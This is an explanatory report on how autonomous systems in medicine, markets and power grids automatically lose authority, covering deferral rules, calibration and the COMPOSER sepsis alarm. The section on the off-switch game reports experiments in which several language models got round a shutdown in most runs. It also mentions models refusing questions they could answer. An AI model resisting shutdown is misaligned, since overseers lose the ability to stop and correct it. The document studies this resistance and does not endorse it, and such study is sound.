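# Automatic Limits on the Authority of Autonomous Systems in Medicine, Markets and Power Grids

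## What it means for a system to lose authority automatically

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a person approving each one. Some of the autonomous systems used in hospitals, stock markets and electricity grids automatically lose permission to act when their information degrades, conditions look unfamiliar, or a measured quantity leaves its normal range. Whether AI in high-stakes work should operate on the same terms, and how to build it that way, are open questions. Research on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, has so far given these questions little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 72 addressed authority. It found mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions, but almost none for revoking them while the agent is running.

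Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed and a chosen distance behind the vehicle in front, is a simple but complete example of a system that can lose authority automatically. *Authority* is the set of actions a system may carry out without fresh approval from a person or another system. While cruise control is on, its authority covers accelerating and braking, up to the speed the driver has set. Authority differs from ability. When cruise control cancels, the engine and brakes still work as well as before, but the system no longer has permission to use them.

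A *contraction* is an automatic reduction of a system's authority when a stated condition, the *trigger*, holds. Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, a page of the owner's manual, lists about twenty triggers, including dirt over the camera, skidding tyres and too short a gap to the next car. When one of them cancels the system, a beeper sounds, a message appears and control returns to the driver. The *fallback* is whatever decides or happens after a contraction, in this case the driver. It can also be a simpler controller, a pause or a disconnection. If the car stands still for more than ten minutes, the system may cancel and the parking brake comes on automatically.

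*Restoration* is the return of authority after a system loses it, together with the rule that governs that return. According to ManualsLib's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, the driver should wait until the condition that caused the cancellation improves, then press the resume button. Restoration therefore requires the driver to judge that the problem has passed and to act. Honda's ordinary cruise control, which doesn't respond to other traffic, adds a numerical rule: it cancels at 17 mph or less, and the driver cannot resume it below 20 mph. The gap keeps the system from repeatedly switching on and off when the car hovers around a single speed. Restoring authority too quickly can also cause problems. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in part of the US power grid, describes a tendency to re-energise equipment quickly after a protective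 disconnection, without thorough diagnosis, which can set off the same malfunction again.

A contraction can remove only part of a system's authority. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes three increasingly strict limits for AI in operations such as logistics and power supply. A breach of a hard threshold narrows the permitted actions, persistent breaches switch the system to a more conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state makes human approval compulsory before the system commits to any action. The smallest contraction is a *deferral*, in which the system passes one decision to someone else and continues to decide the other cases. The share of cases it still decides itself is its *coverage*. Deferral is worthwhile when its drawbacks are smaller than the harm from the errors it prevents.

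### Caps, contractions and habits

Honda also warns that its adaptive system has limited braking capability and may not stop the car in time if the vehicle ahead stops quickly. This limit is a fixed cap, which applies in all conditions without relying on a sensor to trigger it. A contraction depends on conditions, so it can leave a system with wide authority on ordinary days and little on bad ones, but only if the trigger fires when it should. Most real designs use both. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) is one of several recent proposals to apply contraction to AI agents. In it, the agent's principal declares a ceiling, and the agent's current authority shrinks and recovers beneath that ceiling as the evidence supporting it changes.

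Caps and contractions can both be *structural limits*, which are enforced by something outside the system's own judgement, such as an interlock, a permission list or an exchange rule. For example, pressing the brake pedal in a moving car cancels cruise control whatever the software has computed about the traffic. Developers can also train or instruct a language model to stop and consult a person when it is unsure, and often it will. But this relies on the same judgement that is in question, and a model that is wrong but confident doesn't meet the condition for asking. Dai and colleagues make a related point about written instructions to a model, writing that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". A trained habit of asking for help is still useful because it can respond to situations that no designer wrote a rule for, but it gives no assurance that the model will stop.

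### Three kinds of trigger

One kind of trigger uses a number that the system computes to estimate how uncertain its own output is, such as the probability that the shape ahead is a car, or how much the current scene differs from those in its training data. Such a trigger is only as reliable as the system's *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. If a detector mistakes a shadow for a car with 99% confidence, the trigger will not trip. Cruise control has only a rough counterpart, since it may cancel when it cannot detect the vehicle ahead.

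Loss of information is a separate case, in which something the system needs has not arrived or has become unreadable. Mud on the windscreen can cause this, as can snow or ice on the radar, which Honda's *ACC Warning Message Comes Back On After S/B 21-068* (2021) names as the likely reason when a warning returns in freezing weather after a repair. Checking for a missing input can be far simpler than making the decision that depends on it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software built on language models, between doubt about an output and doubt about whether the information needed to proceed is there. It adds doubt about operating conditions, where the evidence and safeguards may not be enough to justify continuing at all.

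The remaining kind of trigger is a measured quantity leaving its range. This need not involve any uncertainty, since ordinary cruise control can cancel at 17 mph when the speedometer is exactly right. Strictly, only the other two triggers, a system's low confidence in its own output and the loss of information, are forms of uncertainty. Many real safeguards nevertheless use a measured quantity as a stand-in for uncertainty. When tyres skid, for example, the controller's assumptions about braking probably no longer hold, though the skid does not prove that its estimate of road conditions is wrong. Designers have good reasons to prefer the stand-in, because a speed or a voltage is easy to measure and audit, and the rule works even when the controller cannot estimate its own reliability.

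The weakness is that the measured quantity may not reflect the danger. A share price may fall by a tenth because the company is worth a tenth less. A car may follow something that isn't there at a steady 60 mph while every gauge reads normal.

Where a trigger comes from is also separate from who enforces it. An outside gate can block any action for which the model's confidence score falls below a threshold. The model cannot override the gate, so the limit is structural, but the gate will still allow a wrong action if the score is high enough.

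### False trips and missed trips

A *false trip* is a contraction of authority that was not needed. For example, Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Cancellation While Driving (P2583-76)* (2026), a bulletin to repair shops about CR-V models from 2023 to 2026, reports that the system may cancel unexpectedly and may display a message to clean the radar. The remedy is a software update, which suggests that a dirty radar was not the cause. A driver who sees the message cannot easily tell whether it is a false trip or there really is ice on the sensor.

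A *missed trip* is a needed contraction that did not happen. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into FSD, Tesla's far more ambitious driving software. The agency is concerned that the part of FSD meant to detect degraded visibility may fail to detect it and to warn the driver appropriately. Its summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek, a news site, quotes the agency as finding that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when the agency sent Tesla its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which refers to a "potential failure" to alert drivers in time. If the concern is borne out, the driver was available as a fallback, but the system did not prompt them to take over when it should have.

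Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a camera check gives a windscreen a dirt score from 0 to 100 and cancels cruise control above 60. Some clean windscreens will score 65 in low sun, and some dirty ones will score 55. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch those dirty windscreens but also cancel cruise control for more clean ones. Raising it to 70 would keep cruise control on for the clean windscreens that score 65 but miss more dirty ones. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as the scores of clean and dirty windscreens overlap.

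Grid engineers have long worked with this trade-off and have names for its two sides. A protective relay measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras (2016), in *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity*, call tripping when required "dependability" and not tripping when not required "security". With two relays on a line, an engineer can wire their contacts in parallel, so that either one can open the breaker, or in series, so that both must signal before it opens. Some schemes that protect wide areas, where security matters a great deal, use three relays and act when any two signal. Invented figures can show the effect, with each relay missing 1% of real faults and tripping falsely on 1% of harmless disturbances, independently of the others.

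| Arrangement | Missed trips per 10,000 faults | False trips per 10,000 harmless disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 100 | 100 |
| Two in parallel (either trips) | 1 | 199 |
| Two in series (both must agree) | 199 | 1 |
| Two out of three | about 3 | about 3 |

The rule includes "usually" because extra independent evidence can lower both errors at once, as the last row shows. But independence is hard to get, and three relays with the same wrong setting will fail together. WECC, which monitors the grid of western North America, attributed 41% of protection errors there in 2024 to incorrect settings (*2024 Misoperations Report*, 2025).

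Avoiding mistaken action also takes time. Altuve and colleagues explain that a relay that examines a longer stretch of the signal is less likely to react to faults outside its own zone, but acts later. Dai and colleagues recommend that designers of AI systems set thresholds by explicitly balancing missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of the people who review cases, a factor with no equivalent in a relay.

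Grids are also one of the few places where anyone routinely counts these errors. The official term is "misoperation", which, according to ReliabilityFirst, includes failing to operate, operating late and operating when not required. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations against 1,223 protection operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Six of the 53 were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC treats these as more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system for longer and more distant equipment has to clear it. An earlier study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category in US data. That fits the bias towards dependability that Altuve and colleagues describe among protection engineers, which is harder to defend where power has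 no other route, but engineers can often tolerate losing a line needlessly because it does.

### The three sectors

In medicine, automated systems are mostly software that reads a patient's record and produces a warning, a recommendation or, more recently, a decision such as renewing a prescription. A warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has to come within hours, and a routine renewal can often wait a day, so a clinician usually has time to take over, if one is free. When the software stops, care continues without it. But staff may not notice that it has stopped, and may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the patient is well when the software has made no assessment.

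In financial markets, trading programs send and cancel orders in well under a thousandth of a second, and an exchange's computers match buyers with sellers without anyone approving each trade. No person can step in at that speed, so the usual safeguard is to halt trading temporarily, in one share or in the whole market. Stopping affects investors, who cannot sell what they own or observe its current price during the halt. A halt applies to human traders as well as software, so the exchange does not need to determine which of them moved the price.

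Electricity grids have even less room for a pause, because generation and consumption have to match at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the current, which North American operators keep close to 60 cycles per second. When Wyoming and South Dakota suffered a large loss of generation and load in late 2025, WECC recorded twelve minutes of instability, but the frequency stayed between 59.83 and 60.08. Automatic controls adjust output continuously, and high-speed relays respond in less than one cycle, about a sixtieth of a second. Stopping a power station means disconnecting it from the grid, which protects its equipment but leaves other stations to make up its output. If enough of them disconnect too, the failure spreads. Grid rules therefore require *ride-through*, which means staying connected during a disturbance of stated size and length.

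A protective relay compares measurements with settings that an engineer chose in advance, and it does not learn from the result. Relays and trading halts are therefore analogies for AI, not examples of it. They provide a good deal of evidence about where to set a threshold and how to restore service, but almost none about whether a learned model can detect when a task is beyond its competence.

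## When giving up a decision is better than making it

A pattern-recognition program assigns each input to a class. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best possible rule for when such a program should decline to classify an input it might get wrong. The same reasoning applies whenever a system defers a decision.

Let p be the probability that the system's decision is wrong and L the cost of an error. Acting then has an expected cost of pL. Handing the case over costs d, in delay and in someone's time, and the fallback is itself wrong with probability q, so the expected cost of deferring is d + qL. The system should act only if

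pL < d + qL, which is the same as p < d/L + q.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the textbook form of this rule, in which each rejected case has a single cost c and an error has a cost of 1. The program rejects a case when the probability that its best answer is correct is 1 − c or less. Replacing c with d/L + q separates the cost of asking, d/L, from the probability q that whoever answers is wrong.

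Suppose software sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. An error counts as a loss of 100, a dermatologist's review counts as a loss of 4, and the dermatologist is wrong 2.5% of the time. The software should then refer a photograph to the dermatologist when its own chance of error is above 4/100 + 0.025, or 6.5%. If the clinic is busy and the longer wait raises the loss from a review to 15, this threshold rises to 17.5%.

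| True chance of error | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring, normal day | Cost of deferring, congested day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| 12% | 12 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 6.5 | 17.5 |

A photograph on which the software has a 12% chance of error should go to the dermatologist on a normal day but stay with the software on a congested one, so a fixed confidence threshold cannot give the right decision on both days. Overloaded reviewers probably also make more mistakes, which would raise q as well as d. The value of q has to reflect the cases the software hands over, which tend to be hard, so a dermatologist's average error rate will usually be too low an estimate.

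When there are only two possible answers, the likelier one has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so under this rule the software should never defer if d/L + q exceeds 0.5.

All of this assumes that the software's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose it states a 3% chance of error for a group of photographs but is wrong on 12% of them. On a normal day it keeps them, because the expected cost appears to be 3 per photograph, against 6.5 for deferring. The real cost is 12, so the clinic loses 5.5 per photograph, or 5,500 over a thousand. On the congested day the same misstatement does no harm, because 3% and 12% are both below 17.5%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. If the threshold for answering is 80% confidence, it makes no difference whether the true figure is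 88% or 96%. Bad calibration does harm when it moves cases across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Coverage and accuracy

Hospitals seldom have an agreed way to weigh an error against a handover, but selective prediction doesn't need one. The system ranks its cases from most to least certain, decides the top share itself and defers the rest. The designer chooses the size of that share, called the coverage. If the system tends to be right more often when it is more certain, its accuracy on the cases it decides rises as coverage falls.

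Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, tried this on images from inside the digestive tract. They trained five neural networks to tell abnormal findings, such as polyps and ulcerative colitis, from normal anatomy, and averaged the five probabilities. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the averaged probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. To mimic equipment new to the software, they trained and validated the networks on 837 images of the same resolution and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions.

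| Coverage | Images kept | Images deferred | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 0 | 0.683 |
| 75% | 4,432 | 1,477 | 0.727 |
| 50% | 2,954 | 2,955 | 0.775 |
| 25% | 1,477 | 4,432 | 0.852 |

The software reached 0.852 only by passing three-quarters of the images to people. Most of the improvement came from normal images. Specificity, the share of normal images that the software correctly clears, rose from 0.845 to 0.985. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that it catches, rose from 0.461 to 0.611 (elsewhere the paper gives the starting figure as 0.417). Even among the images it was surest about, the software missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal ones. The published rates imply that about 200 of the roughly 220 errors in the quarter it kept were missed abnormalities, and under this scheme nobody would have checked them.

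An accuracy of 0.852 means an error rate of 14.8%, so at the invented prices above, each retained image costs 14.8 on average, against 6.5 for sending it to a person. By Chow's rule, the clinic would do better to defer the retained quarter too, except on the congested day. This calculation uses the same L for every error, although a missed lesion usually does more harm than a false alarm.

When training and test images came from the same mix of resolutions, the most confident quarter of predictions contained no errors. Selective prediction therefore did best where the software was already about 97% accurate. The comparison is confounded because the mixed-resolution version also trained on far more images, and Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues acknowledge that the small training set accounts for part of the drop.

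They also tried to repair the calibration. On unfamiliar resolutions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 17 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the networks' raw scores by a single number (here about 3), cut the gap to about 4 points. But dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking of cases, so at any given coverage the software would keep the same images and make the same mistakes. In their survey of language-model systems, Xia and colleagues similarly argue that a signal used to sort cases for attention only needs to put them in a useful order, whereas one that controls what a system does next also needs a stable threshold.

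### Learning when a person would do better

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot determine the right answer for some inputs, perhaps because the data support more than one, and more training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training set. A separate filter can catch novel inputs by comparing each input with the training data before it reaches the model. Conformal prediction, covered in the next section, is one way to build such a filter. The filter works with any model and makes it clear why a case went to a person, but it cannot learn from the model's mistakes. Catching ambiguity generally requires the model's own output, so the rejections are only as good as the model's confidence score.

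Both approaches consider only how likely the model is to be wrong. Learned deferral also takes into account how likely the person is to be right, which amounts to estimating q case by case. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It does not change the diagnostic model. It learns from past cases, each with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It finds the score ranges where clinicians did better than the model, and defers new cases in those ranges to clinicians. On archived British breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two-reader process, with no more missed cancers. The test was retrospective, so it could not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases the software chose for them.

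Later work has addressed the staffing problem. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) describes a method that estimates how likely each team member is to err on a given case of suspected fraud, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. This deals directly with the congested day in the mole example, though the analysts in the tests were simulated.

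Deferral has also been proposed for systems built on language models. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) discuss Quicker, which searches the medical literature and drafts a treatment recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes. They want it to defer when the model has little confidence in its reading of the studies. This is different from the studies being weak, because a model can be confident, and correct, that the evidence is poor. They also warn that a system that abstains too readily could delay care, and they recommend counting the valid recommendations it withheld as well as the bad ones it issued. Zhang and Fu did not test these proposals.

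### How well language models know when they are wrong

Whether any of this works for a language model depends on how reliable its confidence estimates are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each for an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

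They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions.

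The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. One volunteer is also a weak human baseline, and few decisions in a hospital or a control room come with four options. Still, the models' scores differed too much to ignore, and newer models didn't always score better. All 15 models are older than the best available at the end of 2026, so the results are better evidence of the need to test each model than of what today's strongest models can do.

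Stating a probability and declining to answer are different skills. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and later had the chance to abstain. In all 16 pairings of a model with a question set, the model abstained more often where its first answer had been wrong, which makes abstention a real sign of error. But the overall abstention rate ranged from 4% to 46%, so a designer cannot assume that one model's behavior will carry over to another model, or even to another type of question.

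The evidence is mixed on what makes models better at judging when to abstain. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, and that GPT-5 did better with moderate or high reasoning effort than with low. But they also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier work in which size alone did not predict how well a model abstained, and small models with special training sometimes beat models ten times larger. It also describes models that both refuse questions they could answer and confidently answer questions that have no answer. Moving a single threshold cannot fix both faults. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more useful test than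 overall accuracy, which is whether a model answers when it should.

### Why a machine might accept correction

So far the designer has imposed the deferral. Other theoretical work examines whether a system could have its own reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, which only the person knows, and switching off is worth 0.

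If the robot acts at once, it gets the average of U over all the possibilities. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the negative values in that average become zeros. Waiting is therefore never worse on average, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a digital assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the average value is 30 when she does. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, there is a 90% chance, by Rob's estimate, that Alice would like the hotel.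 Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but the advantage is only 0.5.

In Chow's terms, the theorem sets both d and q to zero. Asking carries no penalty and the person is never wrong, so the threshold is zero and any chance of error justifies a deferral. Most of the objections give d or q a positive value.

Neth puts q back into the model. Suppose that Alice's reply is misleading with probability e, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception. In the second hotel example the value of asking becomes 40.5 − 41e, which drops below 40, the value of booking without asking, once e passes about 1.2%. The more confident Rob is before asking, the smaller the error rate needed to make asking the worse choice. This matters because the model was supposed to protect people from a machine that is mistaken about what they want, and such a machine, if it is confident, will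 stop asking even when replies are rarely misleading.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen part of this. Their own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad, and it shrinks as the robot's estimate moves away from zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be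 useful, so designers cannot simply add uncertainty to be safe.

Restoring d is even simpler. In the second example, Rob should book outright if Alice's time is worth more than 0.5. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work showing that the main result holds only when human feedback is free. They also object that even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has.

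In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version the computer runs, but neither knows both. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less.

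Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the original reasoning, arguing that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something is badly wrong, and that a machine with any concern for what people want should treat it that way. Thorstad grants that machines may not always do what people want, but thinks it is a much stronger claim that a machine would continue towards catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

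The experiments Thorstad reviews give both sides some support. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) set 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that explaining to three leading models how to comply removed the resistance entirely. Interrupting a maths exercise is a mild test of shutdown, but it is a concern that compliance depended so much on the wording of the instructions.

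Carey (2017) concludes in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error in a machine's model of what people value can remove the machine's incentive to obey. Safety should therefore depend on something smaller, such as one simple module that engineers have verified. An off switch that works whatever the machine has concluded is a structural limit. Uncertainty about what people want can make a machine less inclined to work around that limit, but such uncertainty is a poor replacement for the limit itself.

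### Confident errors and stops that do harm

One objection to contraction in general is that systems can be most confident where they are wrong. The endoscopy results partly support this, since overconfidence rose sharply on unfamiliar images and the model still missed about 200 abnormal images in the quarter it was most confident about. The objection is strong against deferral that relies on a model's confidence alone, but much weaker against triggers that don't depend on it, such as a novelty filter, a check for missing inputs or a limit on a measured quantity. These triggers also miss some cases. Having people check a random sample of the cases a system kept would at least show how many confident errors are getting through.

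The other objection is that some settings have no harmless way to stop. The off-switch game fixes the value of switching off at zero, which is reasonable for a hotel booking but wrong for a car in motorway traffic or a power station whose disconnection can spread a disturbance. Garber and colleagues let this value vary with the situation, and Thorstad likewise argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. Chow's rule can account for this because d includes the harm from stopping. If cutting out in traffic does 60 units of harm and an error does 100, the chance of error needed to justify stopping rises above 60%. A system choosing between two actions should then never cut out, because the better action has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

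That result holds only for that fallback. A car that slows and pulls over may reduce d from 60 to 5, which would lower the threshold to 7.5% if q stays at 2.5%. The case for contraction therefore depends on the fallback at least as much as on the trigger. A designer who sets the threshold before knowing how much loss the fallback causes and how often it fails is guessing two of the rule's four numbers.

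## A sepsis alarm that declines to score unfamiliar patients

The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in many other conditions, and treatment works better the sooner it starts. Many hospitals therefore run software that reads each patient's electronic record, computes a risk score every hour or every few minutes, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. Few of the patients it monitors have sepsis, so even fairly accurate software sends mostly false alarms. If 3 patients in 100 have sepsis, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it sends about four false alerts for every true one.

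The real figures can be worse. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the current sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model. The study covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, with the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who went on to develop sepsis within 12 hours.

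Epic also recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. This simple check for a missing input can remove the score when someone needs it. At the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of septic patients already met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour, with no blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand.

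COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, tests whether a patient's data resemble its training data before it scores the patient. If they don't, it labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour and gives no score. Springer Nature Communities' *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, a post by the developers, compares the test to a circuit breaker that cuts the power when someone plugs a 100-volt appliance into a 220-volt socket.

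### How the test works

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe three stages. The first turns the patient's record into a short list of numbers. COMPOSER uses 34 vital signs and laboratory results, plus six facts such as age and time in hospital. When nobody has repeated a test, it carries the last result forward but multiplies it by a weight that falls with age:

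weight = 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and the model learns α separately for each variable. If α is 1, a new result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. The model rescales every variable so that its average is zero, so an ageing result drifts towards the average. A small neural network then compresses everything into 40 numbers.

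The weighting keeps the model from relying on how often a particular hospital orders tests, which may differ elsewhere. But a patient with few recent results can look average, and Shashikumar and colleagues warn that missing data may produce a low score and a false sense of confidence. This is one reason for the second stage, which uses *conformal prediction*, a method for judging whether a new case fits with a set of known ones.

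COMPOSER stores a set of septic examples and a set of non-septic examples from its training data. It compares the new patient's 40 numbers with those of every example to measure how unusual the patient would be in each set. It then calculates a p-value, the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.

Suppose each set has 20 examples, and the oddness scores of the septic examples run from 1 to 20. A new patient with a score of 12 is no odder than nine of them (those scoring 12 to 20), so p is 9/20, or 0.45. A patient with a score of 20 matches only the oddest example, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. COMPOSER accepts a patient whose p-value is above 0.05 for either set. The table shows four invented patients and what an ordinary conformal classifier would do with the same p-values.

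| Patient | p, septic set | p, non-septic set | Ordinary conformal prediction | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 | Septic | Gives a score |
| B | 0 | 0.35 | Not septic | Gives a score |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | Could be either | Gives a score |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | Neither | Indeterminate |

An ordinary conformal classifier lists every answer it cannot rule out. For patient D, the list is empty. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats an empty list as a sign of an outlier and a reason to abstain. Patient C is familiar but on the borderline between sepsis and something else. COMPOSER passes such patients to its third stage, another small neural network that produces a risk score between 0 and 1. The indeterminate label is therefore a form of novelty rejection.

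Conformal prediction is appealing because it lets the designer choose the rate of false trips in advance. If new patients come from the same population as the stored examples, and the sets are large, a cut-off of 0.05 rejects about 5% of them as misfits. The method offers no such guarantee for missed trips, since a patient can be unusual in a way that the oddness measure doesn't pick up. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of gene activity in sepsis, points out that the guarantee for false trips also lapses when the population changes.

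For COMPOSER, the 5% figure is even less exact, because the stored examples are not a random sample. The developers chose them by searching for the cut-offs on missing data and prediction error that gave the best results, counting a missed case of sepsis as worse than a false alarm. A system using examples chosen this way will probably decline to score more than 5% of ordinary patients, and COMPOSER did.

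*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a conformal model that predicts which patients with sepsis will die. The researchers trained it at one Boston hospital, then tested it there and on a database from many other US hospitals. They set the confidence level at 90%, which allows an error rate of about 10%. The model's error rate was 10.5% in Boston and 11.8% elsewhere, but to stay that close to the target elsewhere, it had to mark 38.6% of patients as "could be either", compared with 29.4% in Boston.

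Yang and colleagues' system never produced an empty list in either place, although 93 of its 103 input variables differed between the two databases. They measured how unusual a patient was from the model's own predicted probability, so an unusual patient who received a confident prediction would have looked ordinary. COMPOSER compares the patient's data directly, and can reject a patient whatever the risk score would have been.

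COMPOSER has little authority because it can only send alerts. When it marks a patient indeterminate, it loses that authority for that patient for one hour, and the patient's existing care continues. The software repeats the test every hour and may accept the patient once new results arrive, which automatically restores its authority. Gabriel Wardi, one of the developers, compared this in Physician's Weekly to a physician who says "I'm not sure" and waits for more data.

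### The 2021 validation

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two academic health systems, UCSD and Emory University. The test covered more than six million hourly predictions.

| Unit | Non-septic hours marked indeterminate | Septic hours marked indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
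| Emergency | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Separate septic and non-septic sets helped produce this difference because the developers could adjust the two rejection rates independently. Sicker patients also tend to have more tests, which probably makes their records look less strange. Across the six groups of patients, a median of only about 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours rejected.

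In every group, COMPOSER sent at least one alert during the septic period for more than 90% of septic patients, and it missed between 4% and 10%. Only about 1% were labeled indeterminate throughout, so most of the missed patients must have received at least one score, but none high enough to trigger an alert. The indeterminate label did little harm to septic patients, but it did not prevent misses among the patients COMPOSER scored.

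COMPOSER's main result was 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. In intensive care at the second hospital system, an ordinary neural network sent 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and COMPOSER sent 0.043. For a 20-bed unit, that is about six an hour compared with fewer than one. In the emergency departments, the neural network's rate was 0.172 and COMPOSER's was 0.038.

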